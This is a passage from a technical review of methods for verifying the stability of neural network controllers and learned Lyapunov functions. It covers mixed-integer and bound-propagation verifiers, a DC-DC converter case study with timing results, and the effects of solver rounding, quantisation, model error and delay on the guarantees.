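The enlargement matters more than the choice of function in most rows. For the pendulum, it multiplies the average area by four to seven. The certified sets still fill only a small part of the boxes on which V decreases. The PLNet's set covers 23% of the pendulum's training box, and the quadratic function's covers 10%.

One of the five pendulum runs with the convex network and squared 2-norm failed to certify the training box. That run counts as zero in the averages, and without it the average enlarged area would be 264 instead of 211. In four of the five vehicle runs with the ReLU network and 1-norm, the verifier could not certify even the first ring outside the training box. For the pendulum, this ReLU network needed more than nine rounds of training and verification on average, while the PLNet needed one.

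On the vehicle, the plain quadratic function gave a larger region after enlargement than any neural function. The region had more than twice the area of the PLNet's, and the quadratic function took less than half the time. Its shape outside the training box is fixed in advance, while a network's shape is unconstrained where it had no training data. These are good reasons to try a quadratic function before training a network.

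Part of the PLNet's advantage on the pendulum comes from its bounds. The set where V ≤ c contains a ball of radius √(2c)/ν and lies inside a ball of radius √(2c)/μ, so a small ratio ν/μ keeps the set nearly round. In a separate run without a time limit, the enlarged region for the pendulum had an area of 1,511 with a ratio of 2 and 232 with a ratio of 32. For the vehicle, the areas were 27.1 and 18.8.

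The pendulum results probably make all the methods look better than they are. The maximum torque of 6 newton-metres is about eight times the largest torque gravity can exert, so the controller can lift the pendulum from any angle. Also, an angle of 30 radians is nearly five full turns, so much of the certified area repeats the same physical positions.

The certificates do not prove convergence to the equilibrium either, because the verifier skips a neighbourhood of it. Ledesma Martin and Pauli note that, under further conditions, the certificates can establish practical stability, where the state ends up close to the equilibrium, but not asymptotic stability. An eigenvalue check at the equilibrium could complete the proof of convergence if the controller's output there is exact and the skipped neighbourhood lies inside a region where the linear analysis holds.

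### Going through the affine pieces

An MILP solver handles the pieces of a network implicitly. The alternative is to list the pieces and solve a small, easy problem for each. Teichrib considers this intractable even for small networks, but recent programs can handle considerably larger networks than was previously possible.

Vincent and Schwager's reachable polyhedral marching starts in one piece and crosses its faces into the neighbouring pieces until it has visited all of them. To find a region of attraction, it begins with a small invariant set around a stable equilibrium and adds the states that lead into it. In the scalar example, the region grows from |x| ≤ 5/6 to |x| ≤ 1.93 in seven steps. Unlike Teichrib's iteration, the method cannot stall because of a bad starting box, but the region becomes a union of more and more polyhedra.

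SEROAISE, a method that Samanipour and Poonawala published in 2025, first estimates an invariant set and then searches for a piecewise-affine Lyapunov function on that set only. The order matters because a larger set may have no such function. In the scalar example, none exists on |x| ≤ 10 because it would have to decrease at x = 2, where the state does not move. On |x| ≤ 1.9, the function |x| works. For smooth plants, Yarbrough and colleagues object that this line of work analyses a piecewise-linear approximation instead of the plant itself.

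Their own program, Hyperlyve, works with the exact dynamics of systems in continuous time, ẋ = f(x), where V has to fall along the direction of motion. V is a ReLU network, so its gradient is constant on each piece and the condition is

∇V · f(x) < 0.

The only nonlinear part left is f. Hyperlyve computes an affine upper bound on the left side over a box around the piece, then uses linear programming to maximise this bound over the piece itself. If the result is not negative, it splits the box and repeats. Discrete time would be harder because V at the next state depends on which piece that state lands in, so the verifier would have to consider pairs of pieces.

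Hyperlyve lists the pieces layer by layer. The neurons of the first layer cut the domain into polyhedra, and the second layer cuts each of these into smaller ones. The cuts inside one polyhedron do not depend on those inside another, so processor cores can work on different polyhedra without exchanging information. The enumeration also yields the corners of the pieces, and checking positivity requires only these corners.

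The equilibrium must therefore be a corner of V's pieces. If it were inside a piece, V would be affine around it, and an affine function that is zero at the equilibrium and positive on one side is negative on the other. This is why Hyperlyve sets the first-layer biases to zero, so that all its cuts pass through the equilibrium. Yarbrough and colleagues report that the older marching program returns wrong results on such networks.

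The speed of enumeration depends strongly on the network. Hyperlyve listed the 6.4 million pieces of a network with eight inputs and two layers of 256 neurons in under 16 minutes, while reachable polyhedral marching and a program called Relucent both reached the one-hour time limit. On an aircraft collision-avoidance network with 39,835 pieces, Hyperlyve took 8 seconds, reachable polyhedral marching took 350, and Relucent took 1,212. On networks with a few hundred pieces, reachable polyhedral marching was slightly faster than Hyperlyve.

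Yarbrough and colleagues also compared the full process of training and verifying a Lyapunov function. FOSSIL and LyZNet use a solver for nonlinear logical formulas. A two-stage method by Li, Zhong and colleagues estimates the region of attraction and then verifies it on a graphics processor. The table gives average times in seconds, with a limit of one hour. AKP is a small polynomial system, and the pendulum and robot arm have neural network controllers.

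| System | States | FOSSIL | LyZNet | Two-stage method | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AKP, box of ±10 | 2 | 11.6 | 225 | 410 | 8.3 |
| AKP, first variable up to ±100 | 2 | timeout | 175 | timeout | 19 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 703 | 318 | 595 | 11 |
| Lorenz system | 3 | timeout | 251 | 425 | 43 |
| Two-link robot arm | 4 | timeout | timeout | error | 3,194 |
| Epidemic model, 3 nodes | 3 | 2.6 | 150 | not run | 7.0 |
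| Epidemic model, 10 nodes | 10 | timeout | not run | not run | 77 |

The ten-node result is impressive for a method that lists the pieces of V, but V had only 107 pieces in that case. The number of states is only part of the difficulty. The robot arm has just four states, but with 3,010 pieces, training and verification took 53 minutes.

These times do not compare regions of equal meaning. Hyperlyve checks V on a given box, while LyZNet and the two-stage method certify a region of attraction. Yarbrough and colleagues conclude that the system is asymptotically stable throughout the box, but their proof does not show that trajectories stay there. The AKP system,

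ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₁x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₂,

makes the gap visible. From (10, 10), a corner of the smaller box, x₁ grows to about 8,100 before it returns to zero. The system does converge from everywhere, as its inventors proved, but a Lyapunov function checked only on the box cannot establish that.

The repair takes little computation, because the smallest value of V on the boundary of the box lies at a corner of one of the listed pieces. In continuous time a trajectory cannot jump over the boundary, so the states inside the box where V is below this minimum form an invariant set. That set is the region the certificate supports, apart from the neighbourhood of the equilibrium that the verifier skips. Hyperlyve skips 10⁻⁶ in each direction, compared with about 10⁻⁴ for FOSSIL and 10⁻² for LyZNet. Yarbrough and colleagues do not report the sizes of these invariant sets.

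### Bound propagation and polynomial certificates

α,β-CROWN is the best-known alternative to an MILP solver for neural networks. It builds on the CROWN bounds that Sosnin and Tsay compared, and splits the problem where they are too loose. It avoids solving a linear program at every branch and runs well on graphics processors. For a Lyapunov test, it has to bound the network V and the dynamics together, and the looseness of one makes the other worse.

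Yarbrough and colleagues gave α,β-CROWN and a newer verifier, Vibecheck, the same valid Lyapunov functions as Hyperlyve. On the pendulum, α,β-CROWN took 14.7 seconds, Vibecheck 6.9 and Hyperlyve 6.5. Vibecheck was the fastest on the Lorenz system. On the robot arm, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both ran for an hour without an answer, while Hyperlyve finished in 143 seconds. Both also ran for an hour without an answer on the epidemic models with seven or more nodes, which Hyperlyve checked in about three seconds each.

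For functions that fail badly, all three find a first counterexample within about two seconds. Their speeds differ late in training, when few violations remain. On an almost valid function for the robot arm, α,β-CROWN took 53 minutes to find a counterexample and Hyperlyve took 13 seconds. Hyperlyve can also return a counterexample from every piece that has one, which gives the learner many more states to learn from. For an early Lorenz candidate, it found 221 in under 12 seconds.

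Semidefinite and sum-of-squares methods avoid both binary variables and lists of pieces. They search for a polynomial Lyapunov function, and to prove that it is positive and decreasing, they write suitable polynomials as sums of squares. However, a stable system may have no Lyapunov function of the chosen form. The standard example is the AKP system, which converges from every state but has no polynomial Lyapunov function on the whole plane. A polynomial can still work on a bounded box. FOSSIL, which also searches for polynomials but checks them with a different solver, found one for the box of ±10 in 11.6 seconds and failed on the wider box.

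These experiments don't show which verifier certifies the largest region. Yarbrough and colleagues measure time but not area, and Ledesma Martin and Pauli measure area for different functions under the same mixed-integer approach. For a fixed Lyapunov function and domain, any exact verifier with enough time would certify the same set. A faster verifier enlarges the region only by allowing more rounds of training or more rings before time runs out.

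## Tightness and computing time in published experiments

How useful the two bounds are depends on how many states lie between them and how long the solver takes to compute the bounds. *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* reports experiments on both with a DC-DC power converter. The paper shows the regions only as plots, but its model is small enough that some of the missing numbers can be calculated by hand.

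### Measuring the gap

With several state variables, volume is the natural measure of a bound. The engineer draws many random starting states within the state limits and simulates the closed loop from each. The fraction of trajectories that reach a small certified neighbourhood without breaking a limit estimates the size of the constraint-admissible region. With 10,000 starting states, the estimate is usually within one percentage point. Trajectories near the boundary move slowly, so the simulations must run long enough to show whether they reach the neighbourhood.

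The same sample also provides estimates of the size of both bounds, since checking whether a state lies in a polyhedron or an ellipsoid takes a few multiplications. It can be used for the completion set Ω as well, because once the policy has fixed the first input, solving a linear program without binary variables shows whether the plan can be completed.

The simulated region is a better reference for judging a bound than the state limits, which may be much wider than necessary. In the scalar example, the ball |x| ≤ 0.370 fills 3.7% of the allowed range but 18.5% of the region from which the policy converges. The table compares the scalar bounds for the original policy, using the baseline with a one-step horizon.

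| Bound | Extends to | Size relative to the true region |
|---|---|---|
| Ball from the Lipschitz constant | 0.370 | 19% |
| Largest certified sublevel set | 1.333 | 67% |
| Outer bound on Ω | 1.333 | 67% |
| Outer bound from surviving 10 steps | 2.139 | 107% |

The largest sublevel set and the outer bound on Ω coincide, but a third of the convergent states lie outside both. To find how many states are still undecided, the engineer has to compare the sublevel set with the survival bound, which leaves 38% of the states inside the survival bound undecided.

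Volume ratios also shrink as the number of states, n, grows. A set that reaches 90% of the way to the boundary in every direction has 81% of the area in two dimensions and 53% of the volume in six. Taking the n-th root of the ratio makes systems of different sizes comparable.

### The converter and its learned policy

The converter supplies a steady output voltage by switching a current on and off. Its state consists of the inductor current i and the output voltage v. The input u is the duty cycle, the fraction of each switching period for which the switch is on. The linearised model is

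i⁺ = 0.971i − 0.010v + 0.149u

v⁺ = 1.732i + 0.970v + 0.181u

with 0 ≤ i ≤ 0.2, 0 ≤ v ≤ 7 and 0 ≤ u ≤ 1. The controller should hold the converter at a current of 0.05 and a voltage of 5, where the duty cycle is 0.3379. Because the coefficients have only three decimals, the printed model drifts from this equilibrium by about 0.001 in current and 0.002 in voltage at the first step. The calculations below are therefore approximate.

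The baseline MPC has a horizon of 10 steps, with weights of 90 on the current, 1 on the voltage and 1 on the input. Its terminal cost comes from the LQR problem, and its terminal set is the largest set in which the LQR law satisfies every constraint forever.

The learned policy is an unusual network in which an affine layer feeds a small quadratic program with three nonnegative variables. A second affine layer and a clip turn the solution into a duty cycle. Each variable is either zero or positive, so the solution has at most eight affine pieces. Encoding the policy takes three binary variables for the quadratic program and two for the clip. Schwan and colleagues trained the policy on 5,000 states drawn uniformly from the MPC's feasible set.

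The largest difference between the policy and the MPC law was 0.24, almost a quarter of the input range, at a current of 0 and a voltage of 6.79. The policy still passed both the completion test and the direct test of the decrease in cost.

The worst error probably occurs there because the MPC law has to bend sharply near this corner of the state space, and a policy with so few pieces can't easily match the bend. At that state the next current is −0.068 + 0.149u, so every feasible plan must start with a duty cycle of at least about 0.46, whereas the LQR law, which ignores the limits, would choose about −0.05. A shortage of data is a less likely cause, since 5,000 samples are roughly equivalent to a 70 by 70 grid.

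The sign of the error matters more than its size, but the paper gives only the absolute value. If the MPC law applies the minimum of 0.46 and the policy applies 0.24 less, the next current is −0.036 and the state has no completion, whereas if the policy applies 0.24 more, the next current is 0.036, which is allowed.

Schwan and colleagues found that the outer approximation of Ω is smaller than the MPC's feasible set, and they attribute the difference to the approximation error. Some feasible states therefore have no completion. The completion program does not search these states, so its pass does not cover the whole feasible set.

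### Convergence is the easy part

The converter is stable without any feedback. The eigenvalues of its state matrix have magnitude 0.979, so a constant duty cycle of 0.3379 would bring every starting state to the equilibrium if there were no limits on the current and voltage.

The main difficulty is keeping the converter within its limits. If it starts at zero current and zero voltage with this constant duty cycle, the current rises to 0.05, 0.10, 0.14, 0.19 and 0.22, exceeding its limit of 0.2 at the fifth step. For this plant, a bound on the constraint-admissible region is therefore much more informative than a bound on the region of attraction.

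The cost-based tests are stricter than a test of convergence alone. For example, the constant policy fails the direct test close to the equilibrium. If the current is 0.01 above its target and the voltage is on target, the MPC cost rises from 0.0127 to 0.0155 at the next step. Passing the test therefore shows that the learned policy does something useful, even on a plant that would settle without it.

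### How small the inner set is

The paper gives neither the area of its inner approximation nor the number of faces of the outer polyhedron. The ball formula gives an idea of the scale. This calculation uses the original units because the paper mentions no rescaling of the state.

Solving the LQR problem with the printed matrices gives a gain of about (−5.23, −0.36), with norm 5.24. A policy that matches this gain near the equilibrium has a Lipschitz constant of at least 5.24. The formula has to allow for an input that lowers the current when it is already low. The condition that the next current must not be negative then limits the radius to

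0.05/(0.971 + 5.24 × 0.149) ≈ 0.029.

The certified sublevel set is smaller still, because it has to fit inside this ball. The MPC cost rises much faster with the current than with the voltage, so the ellipse is narrow in the current direction. The table gives upper limits on the size of each set, calculated from the printed model.

| Set | Current deviation | Voltage deviation | Share of allowed rectangle |
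|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, with a Lipschitz constant of zero | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.56% |
| Ball, with a Lipschitz constant of 5.24 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.18% |
| Elliptical sublevel set inside that ball | 0.006 | 0.029 | 0.04% |
| Elliptical sublevel set after rescaling the state | 0.029 | 0.13 | 0.8% |
| Largest ellipse inside the terminal set | 0.050 | 0.23 | 2.6% |

Rescaling the state makes the certified set about 20 times larger and adds almost no computing time. The largest ellipse still covers only 2.6% of the rectangle, because the target current is so close to the lower limit. To certify more, the engineer has to use the bisection search described earlier to go beyond the terminal set.

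A policy with a small inner set may still work far from the equilibrium, because the limits in the table depend on the LQR gain and the target current, not on how the learned policy behaves farther away. To judge where the policy actually works, an engineer needs the simulated region, which the paper does not report.

### The tube MPC version

Schwan and colleagues also designed a tube MPC for the same converter that tolerates input disturbances of up to 0.1. They increased the horizon to 20 steps to enlarge the feasible set, then trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons on 5,000 samples. The network's largest error was 0.073, which is below 0.1, so from any initial state in the tube MPC's feasible set it keeps the converter within the state limits and brings it to a neighbourhood of the equilibrium.

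The certified set is that entire feasible set, which is a large practical advantage over an inner set that covers less than 1% of the rectangle.

The drawback is that the planner must reserve part of every range for disturbances. With the LQR gain, a persistent disturbance of 0.1 can move the state by up to 0.031 in current and 0.21 in voltage. The planned current must therefore stay between 0.031 and 0.169, and the planned duty cycle between about 0.125 and 0.875. The real current and duty cycle may use the reserved margins, but some states from which the nominal MPC has a plan may have no plan here. The paper gives no area for either feasible set, so it is unclear how much of this loss the longer horizon recovers.

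The guarantee is also weaker near the target. Once the state is inside the neighbourhood, an error of at most 0.073 can keep the voltage up to 0.15 away from 5, or 3% of the output. Applying the LQR law inside the neighbourhood, as in the theorem discussed earlier, removes this deviation.

According to the paper, the network's last layer clips the control input between −1 and 1, although the duty cycle must lie between 0 and 1. If those numbers are in the original units, an error of 0.073 could produce a slightly negative duty cycle. Clipping at 0 and 1 would prevent this without increasing the error, since the tube MPC's input lies in that range.

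The two versions do not show that one kind of test is better than the other for a given network. The nominal policy has at most eight pieces before clipping, while the tube policy has 100 neurons and a different baseline. A fair comparison would measure the certified area of the same network under both tests.

### The hardware run

The nominal policy ran on an STM32L476, an inexpensive 80 MHz microcontroller. At 10 kHz, the controller has 100 microseconds to compute each input. The policy took between 22.0 and 27.5 microseconds, about a quarter of that time. When the converter started up from zero, it settled in 2.33 milliseconds, and its current and voltage stayed within their limits.

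This is fast for the circuit. According to the model, no controller that respects the current limit can bring the voltage from 0 to 5 in fewer than 17 steps, or 1.7 milliseconds. The policy must therefore have used much of the permitted current during start-up.

Even so, the run does not test the edge of the stability region. It starts at zero current and zero voltage, a corner of the allowed rectangle where every duty cycle between 0 and 1 leads to an allowed next state. Some other corners are more demanding. At a current of 0.2 and a voltage of 0, for example, any duty cycle above about 0.04 pushes the current over its limit.

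The run also starts far outside the calculated inner sets. The starting voltage is 5 below its target, while the largest ellipse in the table extends only 0.23 from the target. The inner construction therefore does not certify the routine operation of switching the converter on. An exact simulation of a few dozen steps can show that the trajectory from this one starting state enters a certified set, so the engineer doesn't need a larger region for it. Other starting states, such as those after a sudden change of load, would need the same check or a larger certified set.

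An engineer could test the edge of the outer approximation by simulating from states just inside and just outside it. The states just inside are more informative. If many simulations from them fail, the outer approximation is loose or the policy loses control after its first step. The paper reports no such test and no hardware run for the tube version. The tube version's network needs 2,650 multiplications per input, and the microcontroller has 8,000 clock cycles between samples, so the implementation would have to be efficient.

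### How the solve times grow

The converter's policy is a small case, with five binary variables of its own. To study larger programs, Schwan and colleagues trained ordinary ReLU networks on 2,000 samples of the same nominal MPC law. They solved every program with Gurobi 9.5, using 32 threads on a workstation.

For the worst-case error, Schwan and colleagues varied the number of hidden layers from one to six and the width of each layer from 10 to 100 neurons, so the largest network had 600 neurons. Computing time grew roughly exponentially with both depth and width. They report the results only in plots, on a scale from 1 to 10,000 seconds (nearly three hours). Their code repository includes scripts to rerun the benchmarks.

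They also varied the MPC horizon for networks with four hidden layers. An earlier version of *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* lists the number of inequalities in each MPC problem.

| Horizon | Inequalities, each with one binary variable |
|---|---|
| 5 | 23 |
| 10 | 38 |
| 15 | 53 |
| 20 | 68 |

Increasing the horizon from 5 to 20 adds 45 binary variables, fewer than half as many as a layer of 100 neurons has, but the solve time still rose noticeably. This agrees with Sosnin and Tsay's finding that the MPC conditions cause much of the difficulty, even when the network has very tight bounds.

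Schwan and colleagues recommend deep networks, because the number of pieces a network can represent grows faster with depth than with width. An engineer may therefore need fewer neurons for the same accuracy. But their timing experiment does not test this recommendation, since adding a layer also added neurons, and they did not compare networks of equal accuracy. Depth also loosens the big-M constants, so two networks with the same number of neurons can differ greatly in how hard they are to verify.

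Large networks may be unnecessary. Sosnin and Tsay cite theoretical results showing that fewer than 100 neurons are typically enough to accurately approximate the MPC law of a low-dimensional linear system. Removing unneeded neurons before verification is therefore one of the easiest ways to save time.

### Which test is fastest

In another experiment, Schwan and colleagues timed three programs on the same networks, which had four hidden layers, using an MPC horizon of 10. The program for the worst-case error was faster than both cost-based stability tests on small networks but slower than both on larger ones. The completion test was faster than the direct test.

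This order is surprising because computing the worst-case error requires only an MILP, while the stability tests have indefinite quadratic objectives. All three programs contain one copy of the network and one set of optimality conditions for an MPC problem, so they have similar numbers of binary variables, and these numbers do not explain the order. Schwan and colleagues suspect that the direct test is slower because of its cascading structure, in which the network's output determines the next state, which in turn determines the inner MPC problem. They do not explain why the error program is slower.

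The times are also hard to transfer to a real design because Schwan and colleagues used these networks to measure computing time and did not tune them to pass. A failing network can be quick to reject, since the solver may stop at the first state with a negative value, while proving that a network passes requires a lower bound of zero over the whole search space. The paper doesn't separate the two cases, so the plots are a rough guide to how long a successful proof would take.

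The completion test is a sensible first choice because it is faster than the direct test and also checks the input limits. The direct test is worth the extra time when the completion test fails, or when many states of interest lack a completion.

### Does the state dimension matter?

Schwan and colleagues note that the complexity "does not depend on the state dimension", and conclude that the method does not necessarily suffer from the curse of dimensionality. This is correct in a narrow sense, because the state variables are continuous and the binary variables come from neurons and inequalities. With ten cells per axis, a grid over the state space would need ten times as many cells for each additional state, while the mixed-integer program gains only a few continuous variables.

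More states usually bring more inequalities. The converter has two limited states and one limited input, and its MPC problem gains three inequalities with every step of the horizon. If a system with ten states and three inputs followed the same pattern, it would gain 13 per step, or 130 over ten steps, compared with 30 for the converter. Each inequality comes with a binary variable. The terminal set may also have many more faces.

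A larger system may also need a larger network, because its MPC law tends to have more pieces. In the stability tests, the solver must also branch on continuous variables because the objective is indefinite, and each additional state adds variables to every step of the plan. Dimension also affects the inner and outer approximations, through the projection of the feasible set and the number of faces.

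All the timing tests in the paper use the two-state converter, so none of them isolates the effect. Earlier results from Sosnin and Tsay on a four-state system suggest some caution. With the simplest bounds, a third of their worst-case-error problems for six-layer networks timed out, which shows that computation can take long even for networks of only 60 neurons. Their computer and horizon differ from those of Schwan and colleagues, so the comparison does not show how much of the time is due to the extra states.

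### Fewer binaries and faster alternatives

Removing unnecessary binary variables can save much time, as in Teichrib's Lipschitz computations described earlier. However, the average speed-up of 58 is a poor guide to the typical gain because it includes an extreme value of 598.

The speed-up applies only to the MPC law. The ball in the inner approximation requires the Lipschitz constant of the learned policy, and an ordinary ReLU network has no MPC inequalities to prune. Pruning should be more useful in the stability tests and the worst-case error program, which contain the optimality conditions of an MPC problem, but the factors of 58 and 598 do not measure its effect there. Teichrib still describes the computational efficiency of mixed-integer methods as a challenge to their wide use in practice.

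Explicit MPC is an alternative for small systems because it keeps the original stability proof, but it can be slow even for them. Schwan and colleagues cite a comparison on another system with two states and one input, in which a network reduced the evaluation time from 12.9 to 1.5 milliseconds and the memory from 518 to 17 kilobytes. They acknowledge that, in the worst case, verification scales worse than the offline computation of explicit MPC, because the computation it needs can grow exponentially with the number of neurons as well as the number of constraints. However, verification can discard many combinations at once through branch and bound, while explicit MPC must list every region.

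Faster online solvers are another alternative. According to EPFL's *Congratulations to Dr. Roland Schwan for obtaining his PhD!* (2026), Schwan's thesis combines the verification framework with new solvers for MPC. With a method for graphics processors, computing time grows logarithmically with the horizon instead of linearly. In experiments with small hovercraft, nonlinear MPC ran entirely on embedded computers with sampling times in the millisecond range. At such speeds an engineer may not need a learned policy, but the converter needs a new input every 0.1 milliseconds.

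### Comparison with statistical validation

Schwan and colleagues argue that their solve times are manageable compared with statistical validation, which simulates the controller from random starting states and infers how often it fails. They cite work by Hertneck and colleagues in which verifying stability with a probability of 99% took roughly 500 hours on a problem about the size of the double integrator. That is 180 times the 10,000 seconds at the top of Schwan and colleagues' time scale.

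The comparison depends heavily on how the statistical test is set up. If an engineer simulates 459 independent random starting states and none fails, then with 99% confidence at most 1% of the states fail. Even at a minute per simulation, this takes less than eight hours, so statistical validation at this level does not generally require the 500 hours.

Sampling needs more simulations when the requirement is stricter. To show with the same confidence that at most one state in a million fails, the engineer needs about 4.6 million simulations without a failure. This number does not depend on the size of the network, so sampling remains possible for networks far too large for a mixed-integer solver.

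A sample of 459 states has a 63% chance of missing a failure region that covers 0.1% of the volume, and such regions are likely to lie near the constraints, where the converter's policy had its largest error. A completed mixed-integer search would find any violation in the set it covers, however small, up to the solver's numerical tolerance. For a large network, an engineer can use sampling to reject poor policies quickly and run the exact search only on those that pass.

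## What the guarantee assumes about the solver, the model and disturbances

Mixed-integer solvers work with rounded numbers, microcontrollers often run a rounded copy of the network, and no plant follows its linear model exactly. Any of these differences can invalidate an otherwise correct proof. Most have a known fix, but it usually shrinks the certified region or weakens the conclusion.

### Solver arithmetic

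A solver treats a binary variable as an integer if it is close enough to 0 or 1, and Gurobi's default tolerance is 10⁻⁵. A large big-M constant magnifies the deviation from an integer. Suppose an engineer encodes the scalar policy with M = 10⁴ in place of the neuron bounds. At x = 0 the second neuron's input is −1, so its output should be 0. But with β₂ = 10⁻⁵, the constraint y₂ ≤ Mβ₂ allows an output as large as 0.1. In the same way, the first neuron can return 1.1 instead of 1.

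The solver therefore accepts any control input between −0.1 and 0.1 at x = 0, where the true input is 0. With M = 10⁶, it accepts any input between −10 and 10, although the actuator's limit is 1. If M is instead set from the neuron bounds for |x| ≤ 4/3, the error is about 0.000006. Teichrib set every big-M constant to 10⁴ when computing the Lipschitz constants of MPC laws. At a tolerance of 10⁻⁵, a slack or multiplier that should be zero could then be as large as 0.1.

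These false values enlarge the set that the solver searches, so they can produce a false counterexample but do not hide a real one. The engineer can detect a false counterexample by evaluating the network at the returned state. Errors in the bounds are more dangerous because they can hide a real counterexample. A solver discards a branch when its linear program appears to have no solution, or none better than the best found so far, and rounding can make either result wrong. Very large constants next to ordinary coefficients make this more likely, so the tight constants in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* improve reliability as well as speed.

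The cost-based stability tests can also accept a controller that settles away from the equilibrium. Their optimum is exactly zero at the equilibrium, so the engineer has to accept results slightly below zero. If the scalar policy has a small offset, u = −1.2x + 0.0005, the completion test has a minimum of about −7 × 10⁻⁷. A threshold of −10⁻⁶ would accept this result, even though the loop settles at 0.0007 instead of zero.

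Ordinary floating-point numbers hold about 16 significant digits, so a computer that adds 1 to 10¹⁷ and then subtracts 10¹⁷ gets 0. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues exploited this kind of error in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021). They built image classifiers whose true robustness differed radically from the value a complete verifier computed, and hid a backdoor that the verifier missed. Adding tiny perturbations to the weights defeated this attack. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), Jia and Rinard took a trained classifier and, without tampering with it, found inputs that contradicted a complete verifier's robustness claims. A controller that an engineer has trained is unlikely to contain weights near 10¹⁷, but one from an outside supplier might.

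Exact solvers avoid rounding altogether. SCIP, an open-source solver, gained a mode in version 10 (2025) that solves MILPs in rational arithmetic. It can also write a certificate, which lists the branches with a proof of the bound in each, and a much simpler program can check it. Each proof is a weighted sum of constraints. In the scalar example, the neuron constraints for |x| ≤ 4/3 imply y₁ ≥ 1.2x + 1 and y₂ ≤ 0.225x + 0.3. Since u = 1 − y₁ + y₂, adding them up gives

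1.5x + u ≤ 0.525x + 0.3 ≤ 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.

Anyone can check this with fractions, without trusting the solver that found the weights.

Exact solving is slower, and SCIP's exact mode handles only linear objectives and constraints. This mode suits the outer bound, the worst-case error and the one-step images, but not the indefinite quadratic stability tests. For those tests, the engineer can require a margin well above the tolerances except near the equilibrium, where an eigenvalue check can be used instead.

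### The network on the device

Engineers often convert a network's weights to lower-precision numbers to save memory and time, and some actuators accept only certain values. Suppose the actuator rounds the scalar policy's output to the nearest multiple of 0.01. When the state is within about 0.004 of zero, the input rounds to 0 and the state grows by half at every step, so the loop no longer settles at zero. But rounding changes the input by at most 0.005, and near zero the loop is x⁺ = 0.3x plus this error, so the state ends up within 0.005/0.7, or about 0.007, of zero.

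Teichrib proposes the same treatment when a polynomial replaces the network so that the controller can run on encrypted data. The engineer bounds the difference between the two functions and adds it to the mixed-integer program as a disturbance. Rounded weights are simpler to handle, because a ReLU network with rounded weights is still a ReLU network and the verifier can encode it directly. The rounding of intermediate results still needs a bound.

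The converter's tube MPC tolerates errors of up to 0.1, and the network's approximation error uses 0.073 of this, which leaves some room for rounding errors. However, Schwan and colleagues note that such a tolerance normally covers the distortion caused by the converter's switching, so rounding errors and switching distortion together would have to fit into the remaining 0.027.

### Model errors, disturbances and delay

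The theorems of Schwan and colleagues assume a linear system with no disturbances and exact state measurements. In the scalar example, the saturated loop is x⁺ = ax − 1 with growth factor a = 1.5, and it moves towards zero only from states below 1/(a − 1). If the real growth factor is 1.6, this threshold falls from 2 to 1.67, and the interval |x| ≤ 1.9, which the one-step programs certified, contains states that diverge. The smaller set |x| ≤ 1.333 remains safe for any growth factor below 1.75.

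An engineer who knows only that the factor lies between 1.4 and 1.6 can run the one-step invariance programs for both values. For any factor in between, the next state lies between the next states for 1.4 and 1.6, so a convex set that contains those two also contains it. If the matrix A is uncertain, the engineer needs one run for each corner of the set of possible matrices.

An unknown disturbance of up to 0.15 per step also moves the tipping point. In the worst case the saturated loop is x⁺ = 1.5x − 0.85, and the state moves towards zero only if it is below 1.7. Measurement errors do less harm far from zero, because the policy applies its full input there anyway. Near zero, an error of up to 0.05 in the measured state changes the input by up to 0.06, and the state ends up within 0.086 of zero. The operator must also allow for the error when checking whether the state is in a certified set,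 because a reading of 1.97 may come from a state of 2.02, which diverges.

Delay can be worse than any of these. If the scalar policy's input arrives one step late, the loop near zero becomes

xₖ₊₁ = 1.5xₖ − 1.2xₖ₋₁.

The product of its two eigenvalues is 1.2, so at least one of them has magnitude above 1 and the equilibrium is unstable. A policy that reduces the state by 70% per step in the model would make the real system oscillate with growing amplitude. To correct this, one can include the previous input in the state vector and verify the enlarged system, which is also linear.

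### Enclosing a nonlinear plant

The piecewise-affine model with which Teichrib encloses a nonlinear plant can have a different error range on each piece. A one-dimensional example is

x⁺ = 0.02x³ − 2x for |x| ≤ 10,

with breaks at ±5.77, where the curve turns. On the middle piece, the error range is ±1.48. The line −4x/3 achieves this. It is furthest from the curve at x = 3.33, where the curve gives −5.93 and the line −4.44, and at the mirror-image point. On the right-hand piece the error lies between −0.88 and 1.48, and the left-hand piece has the opposite range. The affine functions need not meet at the breaks, which leaves more freedom to reduce the error.

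In the MILP, one binary variable per piece selects both the affine function and its error range. An invariance proof applies to the nonlinear plant only if the plant stays within the selected error range around the affine function for every allowed state and input, so checking this at samples is not enough. Teichrib suggests fitting the affine pieces by an MIQP that limits both the errors at the samples and the slopes of the pieces. If the engineer also knows a limit on the plant's slope, the error at any other point can be bounded using its distance to the nearest sample.

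Teichrib's two-state example is a nonlinear version of the double integrator, with a maxout network as its controller:

p⁺ = p + v + 0.5u + 0.025(p² + v²)

v⁺ = v + u + 0.025(p² + v²).

At the start of the simulated trajectory, where p = 5.5 and v = −1.5, the quadratic term adds 0.81 to both variables. MILPs give a small set for each later step, and the real trajectory must pass through all of them. The real trajectory enters the final set T after finitely many steps and stays there.

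The proof ends at T because the error ranges do not shrink near the equilibrium. The quadratic term does shrink, and a separate local proof can use this. At states within distance r of zero, the term has size at most 0.035r‖x‖. A linear controller whose Lyapunov function falls by a fixed proportion at every step can tolerate an error of this form if r is small enough. If T lies inside that neighbourhood, switching to the linear controller in T gives convergence to zero.

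### Certifying an approximation of nonlinear MPC

If the baseline is a nonlinear MPC, its optimality conditions cannot be written as linear constraints, even with binary variables. Two 2026 papers therefore avoid MILPs. In *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Wang, Margellos and Cannon certify a network after training. Their network outputs a complete plan of N inputs, which may break constraints. A correction step linearises the predicted trajectory, finds a nearby plan that satisfies the linearised constraints, and repeats.

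The method was tested on two connected water tanks with a horizon of 10. Of the 6,372 training states, 38.56% had a feasible plan before correction and 99.92% had one after at most ten rounds of correction, which leaves about five states without one. The full solver took 140 milliseconds on average and the corrected network took 1.3, a 105-fold reduction. But the tanks need a new input only every 1.4 seconds, so the full solver would have been fast enough.

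Their stability condition resembles the completion test. If the stage cost is at least q‖x‖², the corrected plan may cost more than the optimal one by at most

η‖x‖² + β, with η < q.

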